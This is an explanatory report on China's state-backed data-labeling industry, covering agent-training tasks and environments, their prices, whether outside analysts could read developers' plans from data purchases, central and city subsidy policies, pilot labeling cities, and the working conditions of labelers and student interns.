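# China's state-promoted data-labeling industry and how much of it foreign analysts can see

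## What agent-training data is and why outsiders would track who buys it

Data labeling, often translated from Chinese as "data annotation", is the work of sorting, cleaning, tagging, writing or grading data so that an AI model can learn from it. The Chinese state promotes the industry, and the government designates and supports a network of cities and industrial parks known as labeling bases. A newer trade supplies Chinese AI developers with agent-training data, which they use to train agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. This data consists of tasks, simulated workplaces, means of grading and recordings of finished work. Outside analysts, meaning researchers, officials or journalists outside China who work by lawful means, might hope to learn something about the developers' plans from their purchases.

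### From tagged images to expert-written tasks

For years labeling was simple, repetitive work. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the firms that sell training data, cites Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at the American data company Mercor, who recalled that workers sorted spam from ordinary mail or marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars, and that any diligent group of people could do it. Chatbots then created demand for workers to read several answers from a model and pick the best. Developers use thousands of these choices to steer training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mercor now also recruits people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard and medalists from mathematics olympiads, who write out solutions step by step and set the standards for grading them.

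The change follows from how developers train a model. In pre-training, the model learns language and general knowledge from enormous amounts of text and code. In post-training, developers use demonstrations, feedback and repeated practice to teach it how to behave and do tasks. Expert-written material goes mostly into post-training because it covers things the internet lacks. A lawyer who revises a contract makes dozens of small choices that never reach a public web page, so somebody has to find lawyers and ask them. Kourabi and Patel (2026) make a similar contrast in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They write that pre-training had the whole internet to draw on, while people must build most post-training tasks from scratch.

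### What a seller delivers

For a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them. They describe a task as an instruction to the model and a grader that checks whether the model has carried it out. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing or running code, and the files and software those actions affect. People in the trade use these terms loosely, and sellers often bundle tasks and environments together.

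Two office tasks described by 硅星人 show how these parts work together. In the easy one, the model has to enter a few invoices into an expense system. The seller builds a working copy of such a system, unconnected to any real company, and supplies the invoices. The model opens an invoice, reads the date and amount, fills in the form, submits it and moves on to the next. The recorded sequence of steps is a trajectory. A verifier, here a short program, then scores the result by comparing the dates and amounts in the system with those on the invoices, which requires no human judgment.

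In a harder task, a manager writes one line asking the model to arrange a trip to Shanghai next week to see someone. The line omits the person's name and the day, so the model has to find both in chat messages, email and the calendar before it can book anything. The seller must therefore build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that are consistent with one another, and put the clue to the person's identity in one place and a scheduling conflict in another. When the model sends an email, the simulated company has to change accordingly. After every attempt, the seller's software must also undo the sent email and the altered records, and it must keep the data from many simultaneous attempts separate. Engineers call such a closed, repeatable environment a sandbox. Many sellers still deliver something cheaper, a recording of a person doing the job with each step marked in advance. A model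 can imitate that recording, but if it tries another route, it may get no response showing where that route leads.

Grading the trip is harder too. A program can confirm that an email went out, but the model may have written to the wrong person or forgotten the attachment. The quality of the arrangements also depends on how comfortable they are for the manager and the host. The seller therefore hires experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a task with no single right answer. The criteria for this trip might include whether the model found the right person, avoided the clash and left enough time to cross the city.

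硅星人 reports tasks with forty or fifty grading criteria and some with more than a hundred. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 24 investment-banking tasks and found between 67 and 128 criteria per task. The tasks came from a larger set that takes a junior banker an average of five hours per task. Two practicing bankers independently graded one agent's work on each task and agreed on 92.1 percent of the criteria, so experts sometimes disagree even on criteria this specific. The verifier for a rubric is usually another AI model. The one that Dücker and colleagues built opens the agent's spreadsheets and slides in the same environment but cannot change the work it grades.

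### How developers use the data and what they pay

Agent-training data is used mainly for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in favor of whatever succeeded. This works only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and a buyer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful as the model improves. Environments last longer, and Kourabi and Patel describe copies of websites as a one-time purchase that developers reuse for later models. A developer that trains agents seriously should therefore need to buy new tasks repeatedly, which could give outsiders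 more chances to notice the orders.

Developers also use environments as tests, though an employee of one startup said demand for training was ten to twenty times the demand for testing. A third use is supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy good trajectories. One founder said that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. Sellers often cannot tell which use a customer intends.

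The interviews give a rough price list. The figure for a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis.

| What the buyer gets | Price reported by Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; in rare cases $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract for one quarter | Often six to seven figures |
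| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

None of the prices is specific to Chinese buyers. They are low compared with the cost of computing. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, which is more than the price of most tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. An order of half a million dollars would be hard to notice in the accounts of a large technology company.

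### Why a purchase might reveal a program

Outsiders who track AI development mostly watch hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses power measurements, cameras at data centers and inspections for undeclared chip clusters. Hardware is a natural choice because, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But it is an unreliable guide. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. The commentary urges governments to also track algorithms, model designs and advances in the use of data.

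Purchases of agent-training data may show outsiders what an AI developer is planning. A developer that wants its model to do accounts or repair software needs tasks of that sort, with verifiers that work. These tasks differ from one buyer to the next, whereas every developer could gather much the same web text for pre-training. Kourabi and Patel conclude that understanding what AI companies procure is "critical to informing lab strategies". An order for tasks has a subject, a quantity and a delivery date, while a shipment of chips doesn't show what a model will be trained to do, because the same chips can train a model for almost anything. Developers' own conduct gives the idea some support, since Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons companies build environments in-house.

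Analysts already use comparable traces. Epoch AI studies job advertisements for signs of how companies acquire computing power and data. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes a plan for a "watchboard" of indicators on Chinese AI. Data purchases have received less attention. Scher catalogs 28 ways of checking compliance with limits on AI research, including the use of financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. Scher mentions reinforcement-learning environments only as something to keep from spreading, and expects improvements in training data to be difficult to detect.

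### What the Chinese developers already make public

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and released a video model, Seedance 2.5, in July 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, launched Qwen4-Max in November and promotes it as better at using professional tools on long tasks (钛媒体, *阿里正式发布Qwen4*). Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes Hy4, which ranked 21st among agents on the comparison site Arena, according to IT之家's weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). DeepSeek, the maker of R1, announced a large upgrade to the agent abilities of its V4-Flash model (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Moonshot, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newest as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3 with large gains in repeated coding, tool use and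 debugging. Z.ai, also from Beijing, makes the GLM series, whose version 5.3 ranked 30th overall on Arena in the same week as Hy4's ranking. MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, released an agent for visual design in August (Chen, 2026, *From building models to task execution*).

Developers have also made much of this work publicly available. In July Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and the main software behind its training, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Chen notes that DeepSeek has released its framework for building agents. Alibaba's earlier Qwen flagships were downloadable, but Qwen4-Max is not, though smaller downloadable Qwen4 models are due to follow, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

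Outsiders don't need purchase records to know that Chinese companies build agents, but a model's weights don't list the tasks it trained on. Purchase records could show the scale of the effort, the kind of work (such as spreadsheets or breaking into computer networks) and the timing, perhaps months before a release. They could also point to a program that a developer had chosen not to announce. Evidence of an unannounced program would be the most valuable to an analyst, but the developer would also have the most reason to hide its purchases in that case.

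### What the inference assumes

This reasoning works only if the developer buys the data, and it may make its own. Software can turn old bug fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub into tasks, with the code before the fix as the problem and the project's own tests as the verifier. Kourabi and Patel describe one such pipeline that turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 usable tasks, and report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also supply trajectories without a data seller. Well-placed observers disagree about who buys. Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that Moonshot was a customer of the American company Surge, but a data supplier told 硅星人, for its November article, that Moonshot seldom buys from outside. Moonshot's habits may have changed between the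 two dates, or one account may be wrong.

An analyst also has to identify the seller and know what it sells. If the seller specializes in agent-training or expert-written data, a developer on its customer list has probably bought that kind of product. The same order placed with a firm that supplies low-paid labeling labor would look like ordinary tagging. Most of the environment startups that Kourabi and Patel surveyed had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so few people know of any given sale. Even an analyst who identifies the seller and its product correctly could take a purchase meant for testing as the start of a training program.

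Finally, outsiders can track a sale only if it leaves a record that a foreigner can lawfully read. Barber and Denain describe a market that "remains largely behind closed doors", and most of the startups in Kourabi and Patel's survey sell under exclusive contracts. Tasks and environments are software, so a seller can deliver them over a network without creating a customs record or anything a satellite could photograph. Any trace would have to come from the contract, the payment, announcements and advertisements by the buyer or seller, or the people who did the work.

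## How the Chinese government supports the labeling industry

Private sellers of agent-training data don't publish their contracts, but Chinese officials publish much of what they do for the labeling industry. Ministries post their plans, state media name the cities the government has chosen, and some cities post subsidy rules with amounts in yuan. These documents show what kinds of data the state is ready to support and how closely they match what agent developers need. Broadly, the central government sets targets and awards titles, while most of the publicly disclosed sums come from cities and provinces.

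### A new agency and seven cities

China's legislature approved the National Data Administration in March 2023, and the agency opened that October under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning body. The agency promotes the use and trade of data, which Chinese policy treats as a "factor of production", an economic input like land, labor or capital. The term appears in the title of one of the agency's early documents, issued with other ministries, *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×" (2024–2026)* (2024). The multiplication sign stands for the gains that officials expect when an industry uses its data.

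Factory logs and hospital scans are of little use for training until someone cleans and tags them, so labeling soon became part of the agency's work. In April 2024 it called for national labeling bases, and in May it picked seven cities to build them. MLex's *Seven Chinese cities selected to pilot AI data annotation development* (2024) lists the cities as Shenyang, Baoding, Datong, Changsha, Chengdu, Hefei and Haikou. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all have their headquarters in other cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen). The bases sell labor and office space to customers elsewhere. Datong, an old coal city west of Beijing, says in its subsidy rules that it wants to become a service center for the capital region's AI industry.

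The seven cities may "go first and try first" (先行先试), a standard official phrase for Chinese pilot programs. Local governments test subsidies, training schemes and partnerships with companies, and the central government spreads what works.

### The Opinions of December 2024

*Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) is the main policy text. Implementation opinions are a form of directive that Chinese ministries send to lower levels of government. The National Development and Reform Commission issued this one with the National Data Administration, the finance ministry and the ministry in charge of employment and social insurance. It is dated 26 December 2024 and went online on 13 January 2025, and CSET has translated it into English. It has no budget of its own, and most of its verbs are "encourage" and "support", which leaves much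 of the spending to local governments.

The ministries' main target is for the industry to grow at a compound annual rate of more than 20 percent by 2027. Three years of growth at 20 percent would make it about 73 percent larger. But the ministries give no starting size, so nobody can check the target from the text alone.

Much of the new demand is supposed to come from the state. The ministries want labeling services included in government procurement categories, so that offices can budget for labeling and buy it as they do software. They tell officials to draw up a directory of public data that needs labeling and to work with companies on models for government business. State-owned enterprises have a separate campaign to make more use of their data. The priority fields are transport, medicine, finance, science, manufacturing and agriculture.

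Labeling companies can claim extra tax deductions for research spending and, if they qualify as high-tech enterprises, pay a 15 percent tax on profits instead of the ordinary 25 percent. Some local governments issue vouchers that cover part of a company's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and the ministries want labeling companies to make full use of them. The ministries also encourage investment by "industrial funds," which are pools of investment money, many with government backing. They promise to bring in "social capital" too, which CSET's translator explains is any money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned banks and companies.

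The translation can also mislead in the opposite direction. One heading is about growing "state-owned asset management or operations entities", but the Chinese term printed beside it, 经营主体, simply means business entities. The measures under it are for labeling companies in general, from small firms to startups worth more than a billion dollars ("unicorns").

The ministries plan certificates at graded skill levels for workers and new occupational standards for AI trainers. Datong uses the certificates to decide how much rent aid a worker gets. For companies, the ministries plan a framework of national standards on labeling technology, quality and capability.

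The ministries' list of software tools that the state should help develop includes one item close to the newer trade, "chain-of-thought-based expert labeling". A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In this kind of labeling, an expert writes or corrects that reasoning step by step, much as Mercor's recruits do, to produce material for post-training. The ministries offer this support for the tools, and their list also includes tools for labeling images and sound and for checking quality. The Opinions don't mention agents, reinforcement learning or simulated environments.

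In its introduction, CSET describes the policy as an attempt to replace a cottage industry of badly paid workers with a high-tech industry of educated ones. It adds that the ministries name no specific techniques to prioritize. This slightly overstates the case, because the Opinions include one item on expert labeling and another on "4D labeling", which tracks objects through space and time, as a self-driving car must. Still, the Opinions gave city officials reading them in 2025 no reason to favor a company that builds practice tasks for agents over one that tags street scenes.

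### What cities and provinces pay

Datong published its rules, in 大同市人民政府办公室's *大同市加快人工智能领域人才就业若干措施* (2024), two weeks before the date on the ministries' Opinions. The rules run for five years from 11 January 2025. The city pays a monthly bonus to people who have worked in its AI sector for at least three months. Employers collect and file the claims, along with labor contracts, social-insurance records and proof of wages. A worker who draws the bonus for the full two years gets about 21,600 yuan, or $3,200. The city defines the AI sector broadly to include data collection, labeling and "data training", as well as chip making, digital trade and "data calling", which probably means call centers.

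Guizhou, a province in the southwest, pays labeling companies according to their size. Its data chief, Zhu Zongyao, told reporters in November 2025 that the province would build the industry on abundant, cheap labor and more than 53,000 graduates a year in data subjects (China Daily, 2025). The province's application guide, *2025年度贵州省鼓励数据产业发展政策项目资金申报指南*, sets thresholds at 300, 1,000 and 5,000 labeling workers, and also at 30 million, 100 million and 500 million yuan of labeling revenue. Officials verify the revenue from the labeling contracts a company signed that year, its settled invoices and its delivery statements. The provincial bureau can therefore see who bought labeling from the companies it pays, but the guide has no provision for publishing those contracts.

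Each year Xiamen, on the southeast coast, picks a number of finished datasets by size, quality and results in use, and refunds part of the investment in them under 厦门市人民政府办公厅's *厦门市促进数据产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025). Shenzhen, a technology center in the south, issues the vouchers that the ministries had in mind. Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases 'vouchers' to support AI research and development* describes "corpus vouchers" for training data and a separate subsidy for renting computing power.

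| Place | Who benefits | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Datong | Worker in the AI sector | 800 yuan a month, 1,000 after a year of continuous work, for at most 24 months |
| Datong | The same worker, for rent | 200 or 300 yuan a month, depending on education or skill certificate, for up to three years |
| Datong | School or association that trains at least 500 people who then keep a job in the sector for three months | 10,000 yuan per trainee |
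| Guizhou | Company whose data workforce reaches a threshold | 1 million to 10 million yuan |
| Xiamen | Builder of a selected dataset | Up to 30 percent of the investment, at most 5 million yuan |
| Shenzhen | Organizations that share and trade training data | Up to 50 million yuan a year in vouchers, for the whole city |
| Shenzhen | Organization renting computing power to train a large model | Up to 50 percent of the contract (60 for startups), at most 10 million yuan |

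Datong's payments, and much of Guizhou's, reward headcount, so they favor a company with 5,000 people tagging pictures. A firm of twenty engineers who build simulated offices gets little from them, even though one of its tasks may sell for more than Datong pays a worker in a year. Guizhou's revenue thresholds suit such a firm better. The lowest is 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million), which a specialist data company could reach with a handful of quarterly contracts at the prices Barber and Denain collected. It would first have to be certified as a labeling company and do business in Guizhou.

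### The industry dataset plan of 2026

After 2024 the National Data Administration shifted its focus from the labeling industry to the datasets it produces. In August 2025 a national standards committee defined the "high-quality dataset", and officials now measure progress by the number of these datasets. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) summarizes the standard, which requires that data be collected and processed, be ready for direct use in training a model, and improve the model's performance. Officials judge quality by scale, security, results, breadth of use and "correct" viewpoint, and a set of compliance indicators bars content that violates "socialist core values". The standard also sorts datasets into three tiers, from encyclopedia-style general knowledge to the internal records of companies and other organizations, which it treats as highly sensitive. By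 the official count, China had 35,000 high-quality datasets in June 2025 and about 120,000 a year later, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026).

In April 2026 the industry ministry and the National Data Administration launched a joint program for 20 industries, including steel, petrochemicals and nonferrous metals. They want companies to produce datasets, industry models and "特色智能体", or specialized agents, by the end of the year, according to 证券时报's *两部门发文实施2026年"模数共振"行动* (2026). The article lists the agents, which are for factories and plants, as a product of the program and does not separately mention data to train them.

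On 15 April, the National Data Administration released a more detailed draft, the *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), for a week of public comment. The plan calls for datasets for every stage of AI development, including pre-training, instruction fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation. For "intelligent agents and other new forms of intelligent applications", it calls for more knowledge bases and knowledge graphs (organized stores of facts), as well as datasets for "complex task planning", reasoning over long stretches, interaction between people and computers, and making and carrying out decisions. It also proposes a register of certified experts to supply professional knowledge for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and demonstration projects under the label "data × intelligent agent".

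This is the closest any of these texts comes to agent-training data. Datasets of those four kinds would cover what an agent does when it books a trip or files invoices, and the experts on the register could write tasks and rubrics. However, the draft does not mention reinforcement-learning environments or verifiers. In the passage on robots, the drafters recommend "emulation, simulation, and synthesis technologies" to make up for scarce data from real machines. They also allow for simulated data where real data is scarce or costly to collect. The same idea could extend to a simulated workplace for an office agent, but the drafters do not propose one.

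The draft also includes more financial measures than the Opinions. It proposes giving data purchases a line in budgets, and asks government departments, state-owned enterprises and AI model companies to take the lead in buying. It encourages local governments to set up special funds, and banks and industrial funds to invest. It also suggests pricing datasets by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. These measures respond to a complaint that China lacks "a market consensus on paying for data", meaning that too many users expect to get it for free.

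The agency issued the final plan on 3 June and posted it on 8 June. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026), an English summary, lists the same six lines of work and end-of-2028 deadline as the draft, and repeats its remark that AI is moving from dialogue toward "decision-making and execution". It does not mention agents by name. A summary of that length could easily omit a phrase, so this is weak evidence that the agency removed the passage. In *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China described a retreat and suspected that officials were struggling with intellectual property in data. The draft had proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use" in copyright.

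The draft named 18 sectors, including e-commerce, health care and public security. Hoffman counts 19 in the final plan, which adds social credit, the government's system of compliance records on companies and people. Hoffman sees the plan as a tool for political control as well as growth, and points to a national platform, in trial operation since 29 April, that lets officials catalog datasets and track their construction.

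### Thirty-two more cities and a state data company

The National Data Administration's draft plan promised more pilot areas for labeling but warned localities against "blindly following the latest trend" and building the same low-grade capacity everywhere. 第一财经's *国家数据局：培育一批数据标注龙头企业、独角兽企业、瞪羚企业* (2026), a business news report on the final plan, gives the corresponding passage without the warning, though its reporter may have shortened the text. Less than three months later, on 28 August, the agency announced 32 more pilot cities at a data-industry fair in Guiyang, Guizhou's capital. 钛媒体's *国家数据局：在32个城市布局新一批数据标注先行先试* (2026) lists the sectors as manufacturing, health care, transport and embodied AI, the official term for robots and other machines with a physical body. The agency also promised to open more high-value data, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more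 cities* (2026).

State media put the number of cities in the data-labeling pilots at 39, as in the report by 高 (2026), *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作*, but this probably counts Changsha twice. Changsha was among the first seven cities and was chosen again in August for construction machinery, according to 吴 (2026), in *再获数据标注国家级试点，长沙工程机械产业智能化按下“加速键”*, so at most 38 different cities can be taking part. 吴 also explains that the first seven have a general remit, while those chosen in the second round specialize by industry.

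Each city's specialty follows its existing industries. Changsha has years of records from the operation and repair of heavy machines, most of them scattered among individual manufacturers. Fuzhou plans to start with data from a network of low-flying drones, according to 福州日报's *福州入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (2026). Xinyu, a steel and lithium city in Jiangxi province, says its steel industry generates more than ten billion structured records a year. The search company Baidu has had an AI data center for labeling work there since June 2022, according to *全省唯一！新余入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (2026), from the city government's news account 新余发布. The national program reached Xinyu four years after Baidu did, which suggests that some of these designations recognize an existing industry more than they create one.

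On 20 October 2026 the central government set up a company for the field, China National Data Group. It is the hundredth state-owned enterprise under direct central administration and is based in Xiong'an, the new city that the government is building south of Beijing. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) names seven founding investors: the State Council, which is China's cabinet; the committee that runs Xiong'an; the carriers China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile; and the grid companies State Grid and China Southern Power Grid. The chairman, Jian Qin, was general manager of China Unicom. The general manager, Chen Ronghui, was a deputy head of the National Data Administration, which writes the data plans that the company will help carry out.

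The group's mandate is to develop and use data resources, support AI and build up the data industry, and it calls itself a "national team" for data services. At the inauguration, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told it to expand data services, speed up data infrastructure and achieve breakthroughs in core technology. China Daily's account of his remarks does not mention labeling or agents. The choice of investors suggests a focus on infrastructure and on the vast operating records of networks and power grids. But the company is less than two months old and could still become a large buyer of labeling.

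### What the state asks for and what agent developers need

Officials' requests give the best idea of the data they want. In a speech on 31 May, Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, called high-quality datasets a foundation for robots that perceive, decide and act, according to China Securities Journal's *National Data Administration* (2026). In June the city of Beijing published its third 2026 list of datasets that organizations are looking for, the *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026). The list begins with data for world models, which predict how physical surroundings change, and for robots. The first entry is for video of hands handling objects, filmed from the wearer's point of view. Other entries are for force readings from robot grippers and recordings of people steering robots by remote control, in one case with 99 percent labeling accuracy. The first entry mentions offices,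 but as places to film someone's hands. A developer of office agents needs a working copy of office software that responds when the model clicks.

The official measure favors the first kind of data. Xinhua puts the 120,000 high-quality datasets at over 1,565 petabytes, an average of about 13 terabytes each. Video and sensor readings quickly fill that much space, but an agent task made up of one written request, a few dozen documents and a grading program might take up a few megabytes. Officials who want to raise their totals therefore have little reason to collect such tasks, however useful they are for training. The standards committee also defined a high-quality dataset as a collection of data, and an environment fits that definition awkwardly because it is a program. The trajectories a model produces in an environment would fit more easily.

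The state and AI developers need some of the same data. The plan covers finance, e-commerce and human resources, where much of the work happens on a screen, as agents' work does. A hospital dataset in which doctors explain their decisions could be used for post-training as well as for a diagnostic system. Both the state and the developers want experts rather than casual workers to do the labeling. But a government that wants AI in steel mills and hospitals has good reason to fund data for those sectors first. Companies already pay for office and coding tasks themselves, but factory owners may see no profit in cleaning up their records of machine failures.

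The most useful public money for an agent developer may be a subsidy for computing rather than labeling. Mechanize estimates that the computing a developer uses on a task costs more than most tasks do. Shenzhen's computing subsidy would cover up to half of that computing bill, within the cap, if the developer rents its chips. State support could also reach sellers of agent-training data. Datong's definition of the AI sector includes "data training", and a firm that sells expert-written tasks could plausibly obtain Guizhou's certification as a labeling company. Its sales would then count as labeling revenue, as sales of tagged photographs do.

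## What the labeling bases produce and for whom

The seven cities that the National Data Administration chose as labeling bases in May 2024 mainly label road scenes, maps, speech, medical images, and video of factories and robots, along with some text for chatbots. About 140,000 people now do this work there. Developers of AI agents need a different product, and there is little evidence that these cities supply it.

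### What goes into a base

A labeling base is mostly a package of cheap offices, subsidies and a steady supply of workers that a city offers to companies. The fullest official description is *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and China Telecom's AI company. The report divides the industry into three levels. AI developers and industrial companies place the orders. Platform companies turn each order into instructions, software and quality checks, then pass the work to labor firms, which hire people to do the labeling.

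City subsidies help the labor firms most. In a 2024 draft policy, Haikou offered companies with at least 200 labeling seats 10,000 yuan per seat a year for up to two years, plus 2,000 yuan per seat a year toward rent for three years. A company with 200 seats would receive 2.4 million yuan in its first year. Guizhou province, which runs its own parks, gives companies free offices and help with wages, and new workers can rent a room for 150 yuan a month, according to 人民网, the website of the People's Daily. In January 2026, the province gave six companies awards totaling 7.3 million yuan, including 1 million for Mengdong because its labeling revenue had passed 30 million yuan for the first time.

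Schools supply many of the workers. Mengdong's founder also runs a vocational college, and Zhou and Chen (2023) report in *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* that 1,461 students worked for the company in 2021 and brought in more than 19 million yuan, or about 13,000 yuan each. "Going to school means going to work," one teacher said. Datong's government website carries *大同市数据产业人才培养实施方案* (2025), a plan by the listed training company 传智教育 to train data workers in the city.

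The cities also need customers, so the National Data Administration held four meetings between October 2024 and June 2025 to bring buyers and labeling companies together. Baoding, a short train ride from Beijing, hopes to label the capital's data under the slogan "京数保标", or "Beijing's data, Baoding's labels". Hefei wants to be a world leader in labeling speech and foreign languages by the end of 2027. Datong is building datasets on energy, tourism, farming and science, and Changsha's fields include manufacturing, health care and geographic information.

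### Why developers send the work inland

Technology companies had set up labeling centers in poor inland provinces years before the government designated any cities as labeling bases. Wu, Muldoon and Xia studied these centers for *Global data empires* (2025), spending 8 to 70 days at each of 11 sites in China between July 2019 and January 2024. They interviewed 192 people, including 102 labelers or their supervisors. The rest were managers, engineers, officials, journalists and researchers. They also watched the daily work and collected policy documents and confidential training materials.

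The sites fell into three types. Wu and colleagues call the company centers "data labelling bases", a narrower use of the term than the government's.

| Type of site | Workers | Customers | Support and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company center | 50 to 100 | One technology company | At least three years without rent, then five with a rent subsidy; 1,500 yuan a month plus piece rates |
| Labeling factory | 500 to 1,000 | Several companies at once | In Chongqing, four free floors of a skyscraper |
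| Brokerage firm | About 20 | Several; passes much of the work on | Venture capital; 1,500 to 3,000 yuan a month at one subcontractor |

Companies' own labeling centers often cost more than outside contractors, even after subsidies, and companies accept this mainly for secrecy. One engineer told the researchers that "the data a company labels reveals what they plan to develop next". A company the study calls B-Tech ran a center in a Guizhou resettlement community, where the local government paid for a "confidentiality room" with surveillance equipment that let headquarters watch the staff. A team leader said B-Tech would never give data of the grade handled there to another contractor. The engineer's remark supports the idea that a developer's purchases reveal its plans. It also means that the most revealing work is the least likely to reach a contractor with several customers, where an outside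 analyst might hear of it.

Wu and colleagues use this material to compare the state's role in China and the United States. The US government subsidizes chip factories, restricts chip exports and supports computing for research, but it leaves labeling to companies, which send much of it to contractors in poorer countries. The Chinese government believes it has an advantage in data and treats labeling as part of its national AI effort. Local governments help run the workplaces, and the central government sets rules for labeling. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to write clear labeling instructions, train their labelers and check samples of the labelers' work.

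Controls on moving data across the border make foreign contractors impractical, so developers on the east coast send labeling to provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Gansu, a practice that Wu and colleagues call "inland-sourcing". This creates jobs in regions that the export factories passed over and lets the government supervise politically sensitive material more closely. At B-Tech's center, officials asked the company to give priority to women with little education, middle-aged people and divorcees.

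The Chinese half of this comparison is much stronger than the American half, which relies on other researchers' publications. Wu and colleagues write that the Chinese state invests heavily in data but give no total. They say in one passage that the local partner employs the workers at company centers, and in another that the technology company does. Their fieldwork ended four months before the government chose its seven cities, so the study is a better guide to the system's origins than to its present output.

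### The work and the people who do it

Road data was the industry's main product for years, and workers still label a great deal of it. 贵阳晚报's *"00后"小伙在贵阳给AI"当老师"* (2026) describes a quality supervisor at a data park in Guiyang whose team labels high-precision maps. Each morning the supervisor opens the previous day's results, records whose work passed the first time and whose lane lines went back for correction, then checks a sample.

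In Qingjian, a poor county in Shaanxi province, He Jie compared photographs of the same stretch of road to find changed signs and keep a navigation service up to date. According to Sixth Tone's *Across China, an Unseen Rural Workforce Is Shaping the Future of AI* (October 2023), He processed more than 20,000 images a day, with a required accuracy of 99 percent. He earned 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month, while local government employees typically earned about 2,000. About 70 percent of Qingjian's labeling workers were mothers born in the 1990s, and the job let them stay with their children. Many of them had grown up without their own parents, who had left to find work in cities.

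The work was already becoming less secure. One worker had made as much as 8,500 yuan in a month with overtime, but software had since taken over many of the simpler jobs. New orders required knowledge of banking and medical terms, and some of his colleagues who had left school early gave up.

Students had less choice. Zhou and Chen interviewed a young woman, identified as Lucy, who spent four months of 2021 at a labeling center in Shandong because her vocational school required the internship for graduation. She sorted audio files, tagged children in surveillance footage and distinguished trees from pedestrians in driving videos. She earned a little over 1,000 yuan a month, about 80 percent of the local minimum wage. A manager elsewhere said that 60 percent of his labelers were students, and that their schools took 600 to 1,000 yuan of their monthly pay of 3,000 to 4,000 yuan. One business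 owner guessed that interns made up 20 to 30 percent of China's data-labeling workforce.

The education ministry's January 2022 rules ban school commissions and "simple, repetitive work", and require employers to pay interns the minimum wage. Complaints continued that year, when a student wrote on the message board of the mayor of Jiuquan, in Gansu province, that a school had forced more than 160 students to label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu told Zhou and Chen that it was not aware of this. Most of their cases date from 2018 to 2022, so the cases are poor evidence of conditions today.

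Training robots has since created a new kind of manual job. The state broadcaster's report *给机器人当"启蒙老师" 数据标注产业正加快发展* (央视新闻, 2026) describes people in Guizhou who record the movements of factory work with lightweight cameras, and others who steer dozens of robots by remote control while sensors record the result. The province has 135 companies and more than 16,000 workers in data collection and labeling. In *给机器人打工了一天*, the blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) describes a colleague's day in a similar job. The employer required no degree or experience but checked that the applicant's hands fitted the recording gloves. From nine in the morning until half past six, the colleague used hand controls to make a two-armed robot repeat the same motions, for 200 to 250 yuan a day.

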